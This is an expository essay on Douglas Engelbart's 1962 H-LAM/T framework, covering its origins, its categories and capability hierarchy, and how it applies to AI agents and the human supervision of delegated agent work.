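# Engelbart's H-LAM/T model: people, tools and practices as one thinking system

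## What Engelbart set out to explain in 1962

The H-LAM/T model is a description of how people think through hard problems. The American electrical engineer Douglas Engelbart set it out in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote at Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The letters stand for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Engelbart's central idea is that these form a single system, so when someone writes an important memo or designs a building, the thinking is the joint product of the person, tools, concepts and learned methods. He calls language, artifacts, methodology and training "augmentation means" because they extend what people can do with only their senses, mind and hands.

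Engelbart (1925–2013) is better known for equipment. At a San Francisco conference in 1968, he showed 2,000 computer professionals the mouse, linked documents and teleconferencing on a shared screen, according to *Douglas Engelbart*, a short biography from Lemelson-MIT, which gave him its $500,000 prize in 1997. All of it ran on NLS, the computer system his laboratory built in the years after the report. He also received the 1997 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The citation, reproduced in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Douglas Engelbart*, lists his "inspiring vision of the future of interactive computing" before his inventions. He first wrote that vision down in full in the 1962 report.

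### How the report came about

Engelbart trained as a radar technician in the US Navy and reached the Philippines just after Japan's surrender in 1945. In a Red Cross library on the island of Leyte, he read a magazine article about machines that would help people handle knowledge. Its author was Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American science during the war. Engelbart then finished his degree and took a steady job at an aeronautics laboratory in California. According to *Douglas Carl Engelbart* (Barnes, 1997), he became engaged at 25 and realized the following Monday that he had met every goal he had set himself. He spent months thinking about a new goal on his drives to work, and in 1951 settled on helping people cope with the complexity and urgency of the world's problems. He already pictured himself working directly with a computer at a display. He had never used a computer,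 but he knew from radar that a machine's signals could drive a screen.

More than ten years passed before Engelbart could publish the idea. His colleagues in graduate school at Berkeley, who fed their computer punched cards, were not receptive to it, and he wrote his doctorate on something else. In 1957 he joined Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization in Menlo Park, where he earned a dozen patents before he had enough standing to pursue his own subject. In his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (1962), he recalled "almost nothing but negative reactions" from people through most of this time and described the coming report as "the public debut of a dream". The Air Force money, he wrote, covered half of his working hours. The institute was joint sponsor of the study.

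The subtitle of the report is *A Conceptual Framework*, and there is a practical reason for that. Engelbart first looked for an established discipline to build on. According to Barnes, researchers in documentation and in artificial intelligence were not interested. He then found a study from the RAND Corporation in which J. L. Kennedy and G. H. Putt argued that research across several disciplines usually has no ready-made framework to fit into, and does better to construct one before it begins. So he constructed one. (The indifference did not run both ways. In the programme summary that he enclosed with his letter to Bush, Engelbart named work in artificial intelligence as perhaps the most useful guide for his own early research.)

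### The problem and the definition

Engelbart starts from the premise that population and output are growing considerably, but the complexity of people's problems is growing even faster. He adds that the need for solutions becomes more urgent as activity speeds up and spreads over the globe. He gives no figures to support this. The premise explains why an air force or a government might pay for the research, but the model does not depend on it, because the question of how a person and a set of tools work together is the same whether or not problems are multiplying.

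Engelbart's report begins by defining its aim. To augment human intellect is to make a person better able to tackle a complicated situation, gain "comprehension to suit his particular needs", and work out solutions. Improvement could mean comprehending a situation faster or better, or gaining a useful degree of comprehension where the situation used to be too complex. It could also mean reaching solutions faster, reaching better ones, or solving problems that had seemed insoluble.

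Half of the list concerns comprehension, which Engelbart treats as more than a step toward an answer. He later describes the system as continuously engaged in two processes, developing comprehension within the individual and solving problems. Either can happen without the other. A driver who follows spoken directions across a strange city can arrive on time without being able to draw a map of the route, and a historian may understand very well how a war began without having a problem to solve. Engelbart calls the increase in capability "a mixture" of his six gains and offers no rule for weighing one against another. His definition therefore leaves open whether better solutions with less understanding would still count as augmentation. There was little reason to ask this in 1962, since the person at the display had to work through the problem to get anything out of the machine.

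Engelbart intends "complex situations" to cover a wide range of work, including the professional problems of diplomats, executives, scientists, attorneys and designers, whether they last twenty minutes or twenty years. He wants a whole way of working, rather than "isolated clever tricks", in which people use hunches and trial and error alongside formal notation and powerful electronics.

### Why he thought intelligence was not the limit

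Engelbart expected large gains because he doubted that native intelligence was holding people back. A person's effectiveness today, he writes, "has little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He reasons that nobody deals with a complex situation directly, because human senses and muscles are limited and a person can comprehend or act only in small steps. People solve big problems by using concepts, tools and procedures to break them into steps of the right size. His example, in the vocabulary of the period, is an "aborigine" who has the same basic sensory, mental and motor abilities as anyone else but cannot drive through traffic, request a library book or call a committee meeting. Such a person lacks the background these actions require, but could acquire it through step-by-step training.

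The example makes it plausible that missing means can hold back an able person. Engelbart draws a broader conclusion from his framework as a whole. He expects that even a well-equipped attorney or physicist, who already commands the language and tools of the trade, has a great deal of capability in reserve. He argues that dozens of disciplines could contribute improvements and that any one improvement should trigger a chain of others. He sees no particular reason why personal effectiveness should not gain as much as personal travel has gained since the days of horses and sailing boats.

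Engelbart still considers intelligence important. He expects memory, intelligence and the perception of patterns to have a compounded effect on the result of a person's work, because they enter into processes at many levels of it at once, and he wants training to develop them as fully as possible. His claim is about where there is room for improvement. He presents it as a hypothesis that needs testing, and he places his own report among the works that offer speculations and possibilities without significant experimental results.

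### The architect and the memex

Before presenting his theory, Engelbart describes an "augmented" architect at work. The architect sits at a screen about three feet on a side, with a small keyboard and a pointer, and designs a building for a steep hillside. The computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", shows him the site from any angle, redraws the excavation as he alters it, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect also follows each future occupant through a day in the building to see how doors swing and where people will get in each other's way. His lists of specifications and considerations grow into a linked structure that records the thinking behind the design. He can store all this on tape so that a builder, a client or another architect can explore the building and the reasoning, and add notes.

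This last feature draws partly on Bush's 1945 article "As We May Think", which Engelbart calls the earliest work relevant to his subject. He quotes the section on the "memex" in full. The memex was an imaginary desk that would hold a person's books, records and letters on microfilm, with screens on top and levers for leafing through the pages. Its essential feature was the trail, a chain of items on a subject that the user built by joining them in pairs, so that one item would call up the other. Bush imagined a reader who wants to know why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the Crusades. The reader links an encyclopedia article to a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and years later copies the entire trail for a friend to insert in his own memex.

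Engelbart points out that a person with ordinary photographic equipment and a filing system could have done much the same, but so slowly that memory and patience would have given out. Once a link takes a single keystroke, people can use methods of work that they would never have attempted before. It is central to his argument that speeding up basic steps makes new kinds of higher-level work practical.

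Bush's influence on Engelbart is harder to judge. Barnes writes that Bush's article inspired Engelbart to make a career of better knowledge tools. Engelbart was more cautious when he wrote to Bush for permission to quote. He said he had come across the article again about three years earlier and was startled by how closely his aims had followed it. He thought it had "probably influenced me quite basically".

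### How the report is built

After the introduction, Engelbart sets out the framework in just under forty pages of rather abstract prose. He advises anyone who finds them "unrewardingly difficult" to skip ahead to the examples and come back later. The examples fill about half of the report. They begin with Bush and with a system of edge-notched cards that Engelbart had used for his own notes for eight years. The next is a story of about forty pages, addressed to "you", in which a friendly and experienced user named Joe demonstrates a computer system several years in the future.

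In an invented scene, Joe works at two nearly horizontal screens with a set of keys under each hand and a light pen within reach. A visitor who has read all the generalizations and expects no surprises cannot follow anything on the screens. Joe explains that newcomers always want to hear about the powerful high-level abilities, but that nobody can explain those without first going through the small, dull-looking ones they are built from. The scene proves nothing, but it illustrates more vividly than the abstract chapters that even a tool that works perfectly makes no sense to someone without the training.

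In the research plan that follows, Engelbart recommends starting with computer programmers, partly because their results are easy to check (one can ask of a program, "Does it actually work?") and partly because better programming would speed up the research itself. Four to six people would develop aids for their own work and start using each one immediately. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time to bring in more scientific method. He closes with a short summary and a plea for action, and asks readers who reject his framework to develop a better one.

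Many readers know only an edited version, Engelbart (1963), *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a chapter in the book *Vistas in Information Handling*. Rowena Swanson, who supervised the project at the Air Force office, extracted and organized the material for it. The chapter keeps the definition and most of the framework, but it omits the architect, the long quotation from Bush and Joe's demonstration, and reduces the research plan to an outline. It also adds a warning that the framework is tentative and should not be taken for a detailed prediction or a collection of facts. The two texts are easy to confuse, and even Barnes gives the 1962 report the chapter's title. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, an admiring account from the organization that promotes his work, describes the full 134-page report as the statement that guided the rest of his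 career.

### AI models, AI agents and AI-run systems

The computer "clerk" in Engelbart's example did small jobs one at a time, as the architect asked. Some software today does much more, and describing it requires a few terms.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training. Its developers run the program on enormous numbers of examples and adjust its internal values until the output is good, rather than writing rules for each task. The best-known models are general-purpose, which *International AI safety report 2025* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains as the ability to do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running programs, searching the web or sending messages. It uses the result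 of each action to choose the next. If someone asks an agent to repair a faulty program, it may read the code, change it, run a test, see the test fail and try something else, without a person choosing any of the steps.

An AI-run system is one in which AI carries out the work and also makes many of the planning and supervising decisions. If a model forecasts demand for a warehouse and the manager decides what to buy, the manager is still running the warehouse. If agents forecast demand, pick the suppliers, place the orders and check the deliveries, and the manager reads a weekly summary, then AI runs it. Many real arrangements will lie somewhere between the two.

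A person comprehends such a system when their mental structure (whatever is organized in the mind that lets them understand, judge and act) is good enough for them to predict, explain, correct and redirect it. The manager comprehends the warehouse if she can say roughly what it will order before a holiday, why it dropped a supplier, how to correct it when it buys too much, and how to redirect it toward a new aim such as less waste. Full shelves don't show that she can do any of this. This standard is more specific than Engelbart's wording, which requires only that comprehension suit a person's particular needs, but the four abilities fairly describe the needs of someone responsible for a system.

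Engelbart had in mind one person at a display, using a computer that performed simple services in thousandths of a second. Applying his model to systems that AI runs raises two questions. The first is how tools and human practices change each other, and whether the practices can keep up when the tools change quickly. The second is whether the model helps anyone judge whether people still understand what such a system is doing.

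## The parts of the system and where its boundary lies

Both questions depend on what belongs to the system. An AI agent that writes a company's purchase orders might count as one of the buyer's tools, something closer to a colleague, or part of the outside world, and the advice would differ in each case. Engelbart's short definitions of the parts settle many cases but leave a few important ones open.

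### What each letter stands for

Engelbart describes the human (H), without formally defining it, as a creature with limited senses and means of movement, with its own drives and needs, that processes information partly consciously and partly unconsciously. Its basic capabilities are the ones that designers cannot usefully change by any means they are willing to consider. How far a finger can extend is basic, but its speed and strength are not, because practice improves them. What counts as part of H therefore depends partly on the project. One project might rule out long retraining, while another might allow years of it, or even special drugs.

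Language (L) is the way a person "parcels out the picture of his world into the concepts" that the mind uses to model it, together with the symbols the person attaches to those concepts and uses in conscious thinking. A sailor looking at a yacht can tell halyards from sheets and has a name for each, while a passenger sees only ropes, so the two have different languages in this sense even if both speak English.

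Artifacts (A) are physical objects designed for human comfort (a chair), for handling things or materials (a crane), or for handling symbols (a pencil). Methodology (M) covers the methods, procedures and strategies a person uses to organize activity toward a goal.

Training (T) is the conditioning a person needs before their skill in using language, artifacts and methodology becomes "operationally effective". Engelbart lists it as a fourth augmentation means, but it differs in kind from the other three because it describes the person's relation to them. He partly acknowledges this when he describes the system as a trained human being together with the other three, and later writes of "these three augmentation means".

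Learning to drive shows the difference. On the first day of lessons, the car is complete, the road signs are up, the highway code explains what "right of way" means, and there is a standard routine for changing lanes, but the learner still cannot drive. Engelbart's explanation is that the mind "neither learns nor acts by large leaps", so the learner has to progress in steps that each depend on earlier ones. He does not list the steps, but a typical course might begin with steering and braking in an empty car park. The learner then practises moving off and changing gear until these take little thought. That frees attention for junctions, where the learner must judge the speed of another car while slowing down, and finally for busy traffic.

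By the end of the course, the learner can drive, though the car and the traffic code haven't changed. The skill also fits the particular means the learner trained with. A British driver who rents a car in France keeps most of the skill but has to relearn which way to look first at a junction.

### The parts at work in a memo

Engelbart uses the example of writing an important memo. It begins with language. Someone must have the concept named "memorandum", which means putting information into a formal package and sending it to a set of people for a certain kind of consideration. The work then breaks down into planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing hard copy and distributing it. The writer must be able to remember and work with each of these concepts too, and the way the writer organizes them is part of the methodology.

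The point at which a writer starts using artifacts depends on the job. A writer can plan, develop and compose a one-paragraph memo entirely in the head. Engelbart calls these steps explicit-human processes, meaning that the person carries them out alone. Typing and distributing the memo are composite processes, which person and tool carry out together. For a long and difficult memo, all five steps may be composite, with the writer using pencil and paper to revise plans and work through successive drafts. Explicit-artifact processes happen entirely inside the tool, such as the movement of a typewriter's linkages after a finger presses a key.

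Engelbart also adds an executive capability, which is needed to call up these steps in the right order. (He calls it the "seventh" capability in both 1962 and his 1963 chapter, although only five come before it in either list.) He then states that executive processes embody all of the system's methodology, so M mostly concerns how people organize and supervise their work.

Engelbart does not point out the role of training in the example, but it is easy to see. A new employee may write excellent letters and own a good typewriter but still have to learn who expects a copy and how much detail a director will read.

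### An inner boundary and an outer one

The human and the artifacts are the only physical components of the system, and a boundary lies between them wherever they exchange energy or information. Engineers in 1962 called this boundary a "man-machine interface" when the artifact was a complex machine, but Engelbart says a "man-artifact interface" has existed for as long as people have used artifacts. At a typewriter, the moving fingers and the key linkages meet at this boundary. They mainly connect deeper processes on each side, where the person chooses a word and the machine prints it.

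The outer boundary separates the whole system from the outside world, which may affect it through either the person or the artifact. Engelbart says little about this boundary because his study concerns what happens inside it. He gives no rule for deciding which objects belong to the system. The closest he comes is a remark that a change in language, artifact or methodology matters only relative to its use within a process. On that reading, the boundary moves with the task, so a dictionary belongs to the memo writer's system while the writer is consulting it, and a dictionary in another office does not. Language and methodology are also hard to locate, since neither is a physical component. The concept of a memo is in the writer's head, but traces of it are also in the office manual and the printed form.

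### Where the intelligence is

Engelbart next asks where the intelligence in such a system comes from, and begins with a computer doing a complicated job. The computer has no intelligent part at any level, although a layperson may suppose that it contains a mysterious thinking device. A programmer could show that the job consists of statements in a programming language, that each statement consists of lesser functions, and that these consist of basic machine commands. A machine designer could continue the breakdown to the storage registers and the adder, a logic designer to the circuits that perform AND, OR and NOT, and a circuit engineer to transistors and resistors. Below these are physical processes that nobody designed.

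Engelbart concludes that the system's intelligence is spread through the hierarchy and depends above all on organization. He calls this synergism, in which separate things cooperate to produce an effect greater than the sum of their separate effects. He considers it the "most likely candidate" for the source of intelligence, and adds that human intelligence "undoubtedly" arises from nerve cells in the same way.

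Tracing the computer's workings down to its parts is a good argument against looking for one intelligent component, but it doesn't show what kind of organization produces intelligence. Engelbart says that every social, living or physical phenomenon seems to rest on a hierarchy of organized functions, which presumably includes hurricanes. Synergism may well be necessary for intelligence, but the concept doesn't distinguish an intelligent arrangement from any other complex one.

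Engelbart argues that when a person works with good concepts, tools and methods, the combination shows more of what people call intelligence than the person could show alone. He writes that "what possesses the amplified intelligence is the resulting H-LAM/T system", while the person's native intelligence does not increase. Language, artifacts, methodology and training are the amplifier. He adds that in this sense people have been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

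### Ashby's amplifier

People who discussed the study with Engelbart jokingly used the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he credits to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied control in machines and living things. Engelbart at first rejected the phrase because he thought the only hope was to match existing intelligence better to the problems. After working out the idea of synergism, he decided that the phrase fitted.

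Ashby had reached the same idea by another route. In his account, an amplifier takes in a little of something and gives out a lot. It can do so only because it draws on a reservoir, and the input controls the flow. A crane driver can lift a locomotive with a small movement of a handle because coal or oil supplies the power. Ashby compares this to a child who manages heavy loads only because a parent does the lifting. He thinks the crane's designer is right that no real amplification occurs, and that the user is also right to see it as entirely real.

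Ashby then argues that solving problems is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. A child who names an object in an intelligence test has picked one word out of all the words there are. Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two alternatives. Suppose the temperature of a water bath must be corrected 100 times a day for a year, each time by either raising or lowering it. The owner would have to make 36,500 one-bit selections. If making a thermostat takes only 1,000 bits of selection, and the thermostat then makes the corrections, the owner's power of selection has grown about 36 times. Ashby reasons that if selection can be amplified, so can intellectual power.

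Another of his calculations supports Engelbart's emphasis on organization. A machine that tested a million atoms a second, one by one, could take about 10⁶⁷ seconds to find one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. If someone could instead ask each second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, the search would take about 242 questions (the base-2 logarithm of 10⁷³), or just over four minutes. The second procedure finishes far sooner even though each step takes a million times as long.

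Ashby's and Engelbart's kinds of amplifier differ in their effect on the person. Ashby imagines twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They cannot adjust every room by hand, but they may be able to keep two thousand air conditioners in repair. Each air conditioner then responds to the temperature of its room without going through the men. This greatly improves control, though the men may know nothing about the rooms. Engelbart wants the system to develop the individual's comprehension as well as solve problems, and Ashby's calculation does not include comprehension.

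Ashby's crane also shows how much Engelbart's claim about ownership depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The amplification is real if the system includes only the user and the tool, but much of the extra intelligence came from the tool's designers if they are counted as part of the system too.

### Five hard cases

Mathematical notation is the easiest case to classify. It is a set of symbols attached to concepts, so it belongs to language, and Engelbart treats it that way when he remarks that Arabic numerals usually represent numerical data much better than Roman ones. Long division is a procedure, so it belongs to methodology, although it depends on the notation. Dividing 768 by 24 on paper is harder when the numbers are written as DCCLXVIII and XXIV.

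A checklist falls into several classes at once. The card is an artifact, the words on it are language, the order of the steps is methodology, and a pilot's or nurse's skill in using it comes from training. Engelbart says people need a list of steps to tick off when a process becomes too complex to supervise in their heads. His definitions classify each aspect of the checklist but not the checklist as a whole, which a designer has little need to classify.

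Habits are harder to classify as either methodology or training. Engelbart lists habit among the sources of executive capability, alongside strategy, intuition and even prejudice, so a habit of reading the conclusion of a contract first counts as methodology, whether or not anyone chose it. But he also describes writing a word with a pencil as a set of trained automatic responses, which sounds like training. The sensible division, which his definitions allow but do not require, is to count the pattern as methodology and the fact that it has become automatic as training.

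The report contains a close precedent for the search engine. Engelbart imagines a cheap pocket device, loaded with cartridges from publishers, that could display any dictionary definition in less than three seconds. He treats it as an artifact and wonders how it would affect vocabulary and schooling. A search engine is also an artifact, made up of software and the physical machines that run it. The words of a query belong to the user's language, and the skill of narrowing a search belongs to methodology. But the company behind the search engine can overnight change how it ranks results. The user's training then no longer quite fits the artifact, and the user may not find out.

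Engelbart's definitions leave unclear where a human assistant belongs. An assistant is not a designed physical object, and has his or her own language, tools, methods and training. Engelbart builds the framework around an individual, and he expressly sets aside the value of human cooperation when discussing how people came to handle symbols outside the head. One could treat the assistant as part of the outside world, or as a second H-LAM/T system joined to the first. The omission is awkward because Joe, the user in the invented demonstration, explains his computer by comparing it to such an assistant. He describes a specialist who knows all the manuals, carries out routine procedures alone, and hands over any step that requires a larger view. The computer's work counts as an artifact process, but the model has no clear place for a person who provides the same service.

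### An AI agent with words and methods of its own

An AI agent works toward "goals delegated by a user", as *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) puts it. By the letter of Engelbart's definitions it is an artifact, since it is a program on a computer that people designed to handle symbols. But it also uses language, has tools and follows procedures. (It has had training too, but in the different sense of adjusting a model's internal values. T refers only to what the person has learned.)

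The agent's methods can come from its own experience. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a service, sold by their company Zep AI, that records agents' attempts at tasks and turns the verified ones into "skills", files that set out when to use a procedure, what steps to take and when to stop. One skill has eight steps for cooling an item and putting it in a receptacle. One AI model drafts the procedures and another checks them against the evidence, and the service can put a skill into use without a human reading it. Skills drawn from a strong model's work raised the success rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. But the weaker models were repeating the same tasks, and most of the gain came on tasks the strong model had already solved.

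Other evidence on whether agents write good procedures is mixed. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents wrote skills for a task and then attempted it in a fresh session. In all three set-ups they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while skills curated for them added 18.2 to 24.8 points. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which scored about 75% with skills it had made itself and 78% with human-written ones. That comparison covers only tasks for which the agent had produced a skill, which may make its results look better than they are. For classification, the existence of the files matters more than their quality, because even a poor skill is a procedure, and the user may never have seen it.

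Engelbart defines methodology as the methods an individual uses to organize his own activity. An agent's procedures fit this definition only if the user knows them and works with them. A user could learn them because they are readable, and the Zep service produces a version for human reviewers with the evidence marked. Until a user learns them, the system contains working methods in which its human is not trained.

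Language raises a similar difficulty. When a tool accepts ordinary English, the user's vocabulary directly affects the product. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) contrasts two students. One asks an agent for a named method of numerical integration and a check that energy is conserved, and the other asks it to "make the ball bounce right". The tool makes every choice that the vague request leaves open. So far this fits Engelbart's L, and the person who knows the concepts has the advantage.

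But the agent may not divide up the world the way the user does. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, even where both use a word such as "sentiment" or "topic". They propose new words for the machine's concepts. Their best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero is not a language model, and Hewitt and colleagues assume the difference in concepts more than they demonstrate it. If they are right, a user and an agent can use the same words and still not share a language in Engelbart's sense.

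In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) contrasted "mechanically extended man", for whom machines are extensions of arm or eye, with "humanly extended machines", whose remaining operators mostly do what proved infeasible to automate. He hoped for a third arrangement, in which a person would think with a computer as with a colleague. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces today's dispute over whether AI should be a tool or a teammate to the difference between Engelbart's artifact and Licklider's colleague. This slightly overstates the difference, since Engelbart's Joe compares his computer to a human helper and Licklider expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years".

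Engelbart's scheme has no name for a machine extended by a human. The person is always at the centre, because the system exists to develop the human's comprehension and pursue the human's goals. This is a reason to keep calling the agent an artifact, since the label makes clear whose goals the work should serve. But the label also makes it easy to overlook the agent's concepts and methods, because people don't expect an artifact such as a pencil to have any. A buyer who uses a purchasing agent would do better to classify it as an artifact and then ask separately what procedures it follows, how it defines terms such as "reliable supplier", and which of these procedures and definitions the buyer has learned.

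### Whether the categories can absorb anything

One objection is that these categories are so flexible that it is hard to imagine anything that would not fit them. A checklist can be artifact, language and methodology at once, and an AI agent can be a tool with methods of its own. A related objection is that no result could count against the model. If an office buys new software and its work does not improve, a defender of the model can say that the staff lacked training. If training makes no difference either, the defender can blame the methods or the concepts.

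The categories can be read as a checklist for designers, in which case overlap does no harm. Engelbart wanted the framework to indicate what changes to working environment, thinking, skills and methods augmentation would involve, to help in judging which existing research was relevant, and to suggest where to start. A hospital installing a new records system benefits from asking what new terms the staff will need, which procedures will have to change and who will teach them, even if some items come up twice. In 1963 Engelbart added a warning that nobody should read the framework as a detailed prediction, which supports this interpretation.

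The reply is good, but it concedes a lot. A checklist doesn't show which of its items matters most in a given case, or how much improving one will achieve, so any such claim needs other evidence. The success of a product designed with the list would not confirm Engelbart's views about synergism or about who possesses the intelligence. One could test whether designers who use the list overlook less than designers who do not, but Engelbart reports no such comparison.

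The H-LAM/T checklist has no entry for other people, although most professional work depends on them, or for methods that operate within the system but aren't the human's own. The second omission mattered very little in 1962, because Joe's philosophy required users to be able to design and build their own computer processes.

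## Who directs the work, from Engelbart's clerk to AI agents

A tool's own methods matter most when they decide what happens next. A buyer may gladly let a machine look up prices but still want to choose which suppliers to ask. Engelbart explains this difference in detail. He treats everything a person can do as a hierarchy of processes, and he separates the processes that do the work from the ones that direct it.

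### The capability hierarchy

People approach a new task by selecting and adapting processes they already have, rather than working out a completely new one. They build up this stock of processes from the basic abilities of their own bodies and minds and those of their artifacts. Engelbart compares the stock to a mechanic's tool kit. He calls it a capability hierarchy, or "repertoire hierarchy", because each process consists of simpler ones. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, and strokes make up a letter. Writing prose draws on planning and composing, and is itself one step in organizing a committee or changing a policy. The same component can serve many larger processes, so someone who gets better at planning will probably write better and run better meetings too.

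The processes in the memo example fall into three types, depending on who carries them out: the person (explicit-human), the tool (explicit-artifact) or both together (composite). Every composite process eventually breaks down into parts that either the person or the tool carries out alone. When someone calls a friend on a mobile phone, the call as a whole is composite, but deciding to call is explicit-human and the phone's search through its contacts is explicit-artifact.

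Engelbart also sorts processes by purpose. Direct-contributive processes produce the result, while executive processes involve understanding the situation, planning, and making sure the steps happen in the right order. In his example of answering a telephone, picking up the receiver and saying hello are direct-contributive. The executive process consists of recognizing what the ringing means, setting the hand moving, and starting the greeting once the receiver is in place.

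Directing a process as simple as writing a word is automatic. Looking up a number and dialling it takes conscious direction, and in the most complex cases a person may need months to understand the situation before planning. Processes are also nested. Someone may be telephoning to call a committee meeting, which is part of setting a budget policy, which is part of estimating how many staff an organization needs. The person has to keep track of all these processes and fill roles ranging from policy maker and goal setter to clerk and janitor. Engelbart writes that people often play several of these roles at once, "or at least have the responsibility of the roles".

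The two ways of sorting processes are independent, although this was easy to miss in 1962, when artifacts took an explicit part only in lower-order capabilities. A typewriter's linkages carry out an explicit-artifact process that directs nothing. An AI agent that works for an hour without human intervention is also carrying out an explicit-artifact process, but its work includes planning, choosing between approaches and checking results, all of which are executive. If all of the methodology lies in the executive processes, as Engelbart holds, then it moves from the person to the artifact when an agent takes over those processes.

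### Contractors and subcontractors

To show how much work directing takes, Engelbart compares each capability in the hierarchy to an independent contractor who plans a job, writes the specifications, subcontracts the work and supervises the people who do it. Each subcontractor does the same, down to the production workers at the bottom.

He then remarks that if the workers could by some magic know what to do and when to do it, the superstructure above them could disappear and "no one would know the difference". Without such magic, supervision is necessary, but it is still a burden, and its size depends on how the work is organized. To take invented numbers, if each contractor supervises five others, 125 workers need 31 contractors (25 directly above them, five above those, and one at the top). If each supervises only two, 128 workers need 127 contractors.

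In an H-LAM/T system, one person does all of this supervision, planning and keeping records for every contractor while dividing attention among them. Most people have had no training in these roles and have learned them by trial and error. Hard problems add to the work, because plans change as the person understands more, and each change requires new specifications throughout the network. Engelbart considers the extra work worthwhile for the freedom of action it allows, but he warns that directing a complex process may be harder than carrying it out.

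For this reason, Engelbart expected significant gains even from a computer that only made executive processes more effective, since people would then have more time and thought for direct-contributive work. AI agents have so far had nearly the opposite effect on the people who use them most. The agents do much of the direct-contributive work, and the people have more executive work to do.

His remark about magic also needs a qualification. Customers might notice no difference if the supervisors vanished, but in an H-LAM/T system the supervisor is the person whose comprehension the system is supposed to develop. Someone who never has to plan or correct the work loses many chances to learn how it is done, and experiments on AI and skill offer some evidence of how much this matters.

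### One supervisor and a hundred tasks

The time needed to direct agents limits how much a person can delegate. Suppose a purchasing manager uses AI agents and each task needs 15 minutes of her direction, including explaining it, answering the agent's questions and checking the result. In an eight-hour day she can direct 32 tasks. If the agents can carry out 100 tasks in that day, directing them all would take 25 hours. Faster agents would not help, because the limit is her time.

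She could check a sample, giving 32 tasks her full attention and letting the other 68 through. If five of the hundred contain a serious mistake and she picks her 32 at random, she will find one or two of them on average, with about a 14% chance of finding none. If only one task contains a serious mistake, she will miss it 68% of the time. She would do better by picking the riskiest tasks, but she would have to know which ones they are.

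She could instead rely on summaries and divide her day evenly, which gives each task just under five minutes. But if the agents write the summaries, they also choose what to mention, and the summaries will omit any mistakes the agents did not notice.

Or she could hand over direction by putting a supervising agent in charge of the hundred tasks. She would spend 15 minutes telling it what she wants and have the rest of the day free. In the contractor model, she would keep the top contract and give away all the others. Agents would then make decisions that had been hers, such as what counts as a reliable supplier or how late a delivery must be before the company complains.

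Engelbart's own answer would have been to make direction cheaper, with displays that let her grasp a task quickly and change it easily. To cover all 100 tasks this way, she would have to do in five minutes what now takes her 15, and understand as much at the end. (She could also hire three more managers or simply run fewer tasks, at a cost in wages or output.)

### How much work people now delegate

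The manager's position is no longer unusual at the companies that build AI agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift from single exchanges with a chatbot to delegated tasks that agents work on alone for minutes or hours. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have published figures on their own staff.

At Anthropic, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August 2026, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. The company's researchers identify human attention as the bottleneck. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring that work. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and it is the work of Engelbart's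 superstructure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, come from agents waiting for a person. A company that sells agents is likely to use them more than most, so these figures may show where other offices are heading, but they are weak evidence of how those offices work now.

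*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports similar numbers, with agents in OpenAI's research organization contributing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. That measure may understate agents' part in planning, since the decision to abandon an experiment fits in a sentence and the code for running one can take thousands of lines. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

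OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, double the share in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

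If an AI agent succeeds at 46% of its tasks, its supervisor is spared less than 46% of the supervision. Unless failures are obvious, as when a program crashes, she has to check the results to find out which tasks succeeded. Success rates for each kind of task are more useful to her than the average, because she can use them to decide where to spend her time.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also estimates who makes the decisions, using about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In a typical session, the user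 wrote about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent.

Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. In the contractor model, though, this division recurs at every level. Each contractor below the top receives a "what" and works out a "how", which becomes the "what" for the next level down. Choosing which files to change, for example, is "execution" to the person who asked for the program but planning for whoever has to change them. So the figures show that people usually hold the upper contracts and agents hold most of the lower ones, many of which are executive in Engelbart's sense. The study leaves out sessions in which no person takes part while the agent runs. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and people presumably direct less of the work in them.

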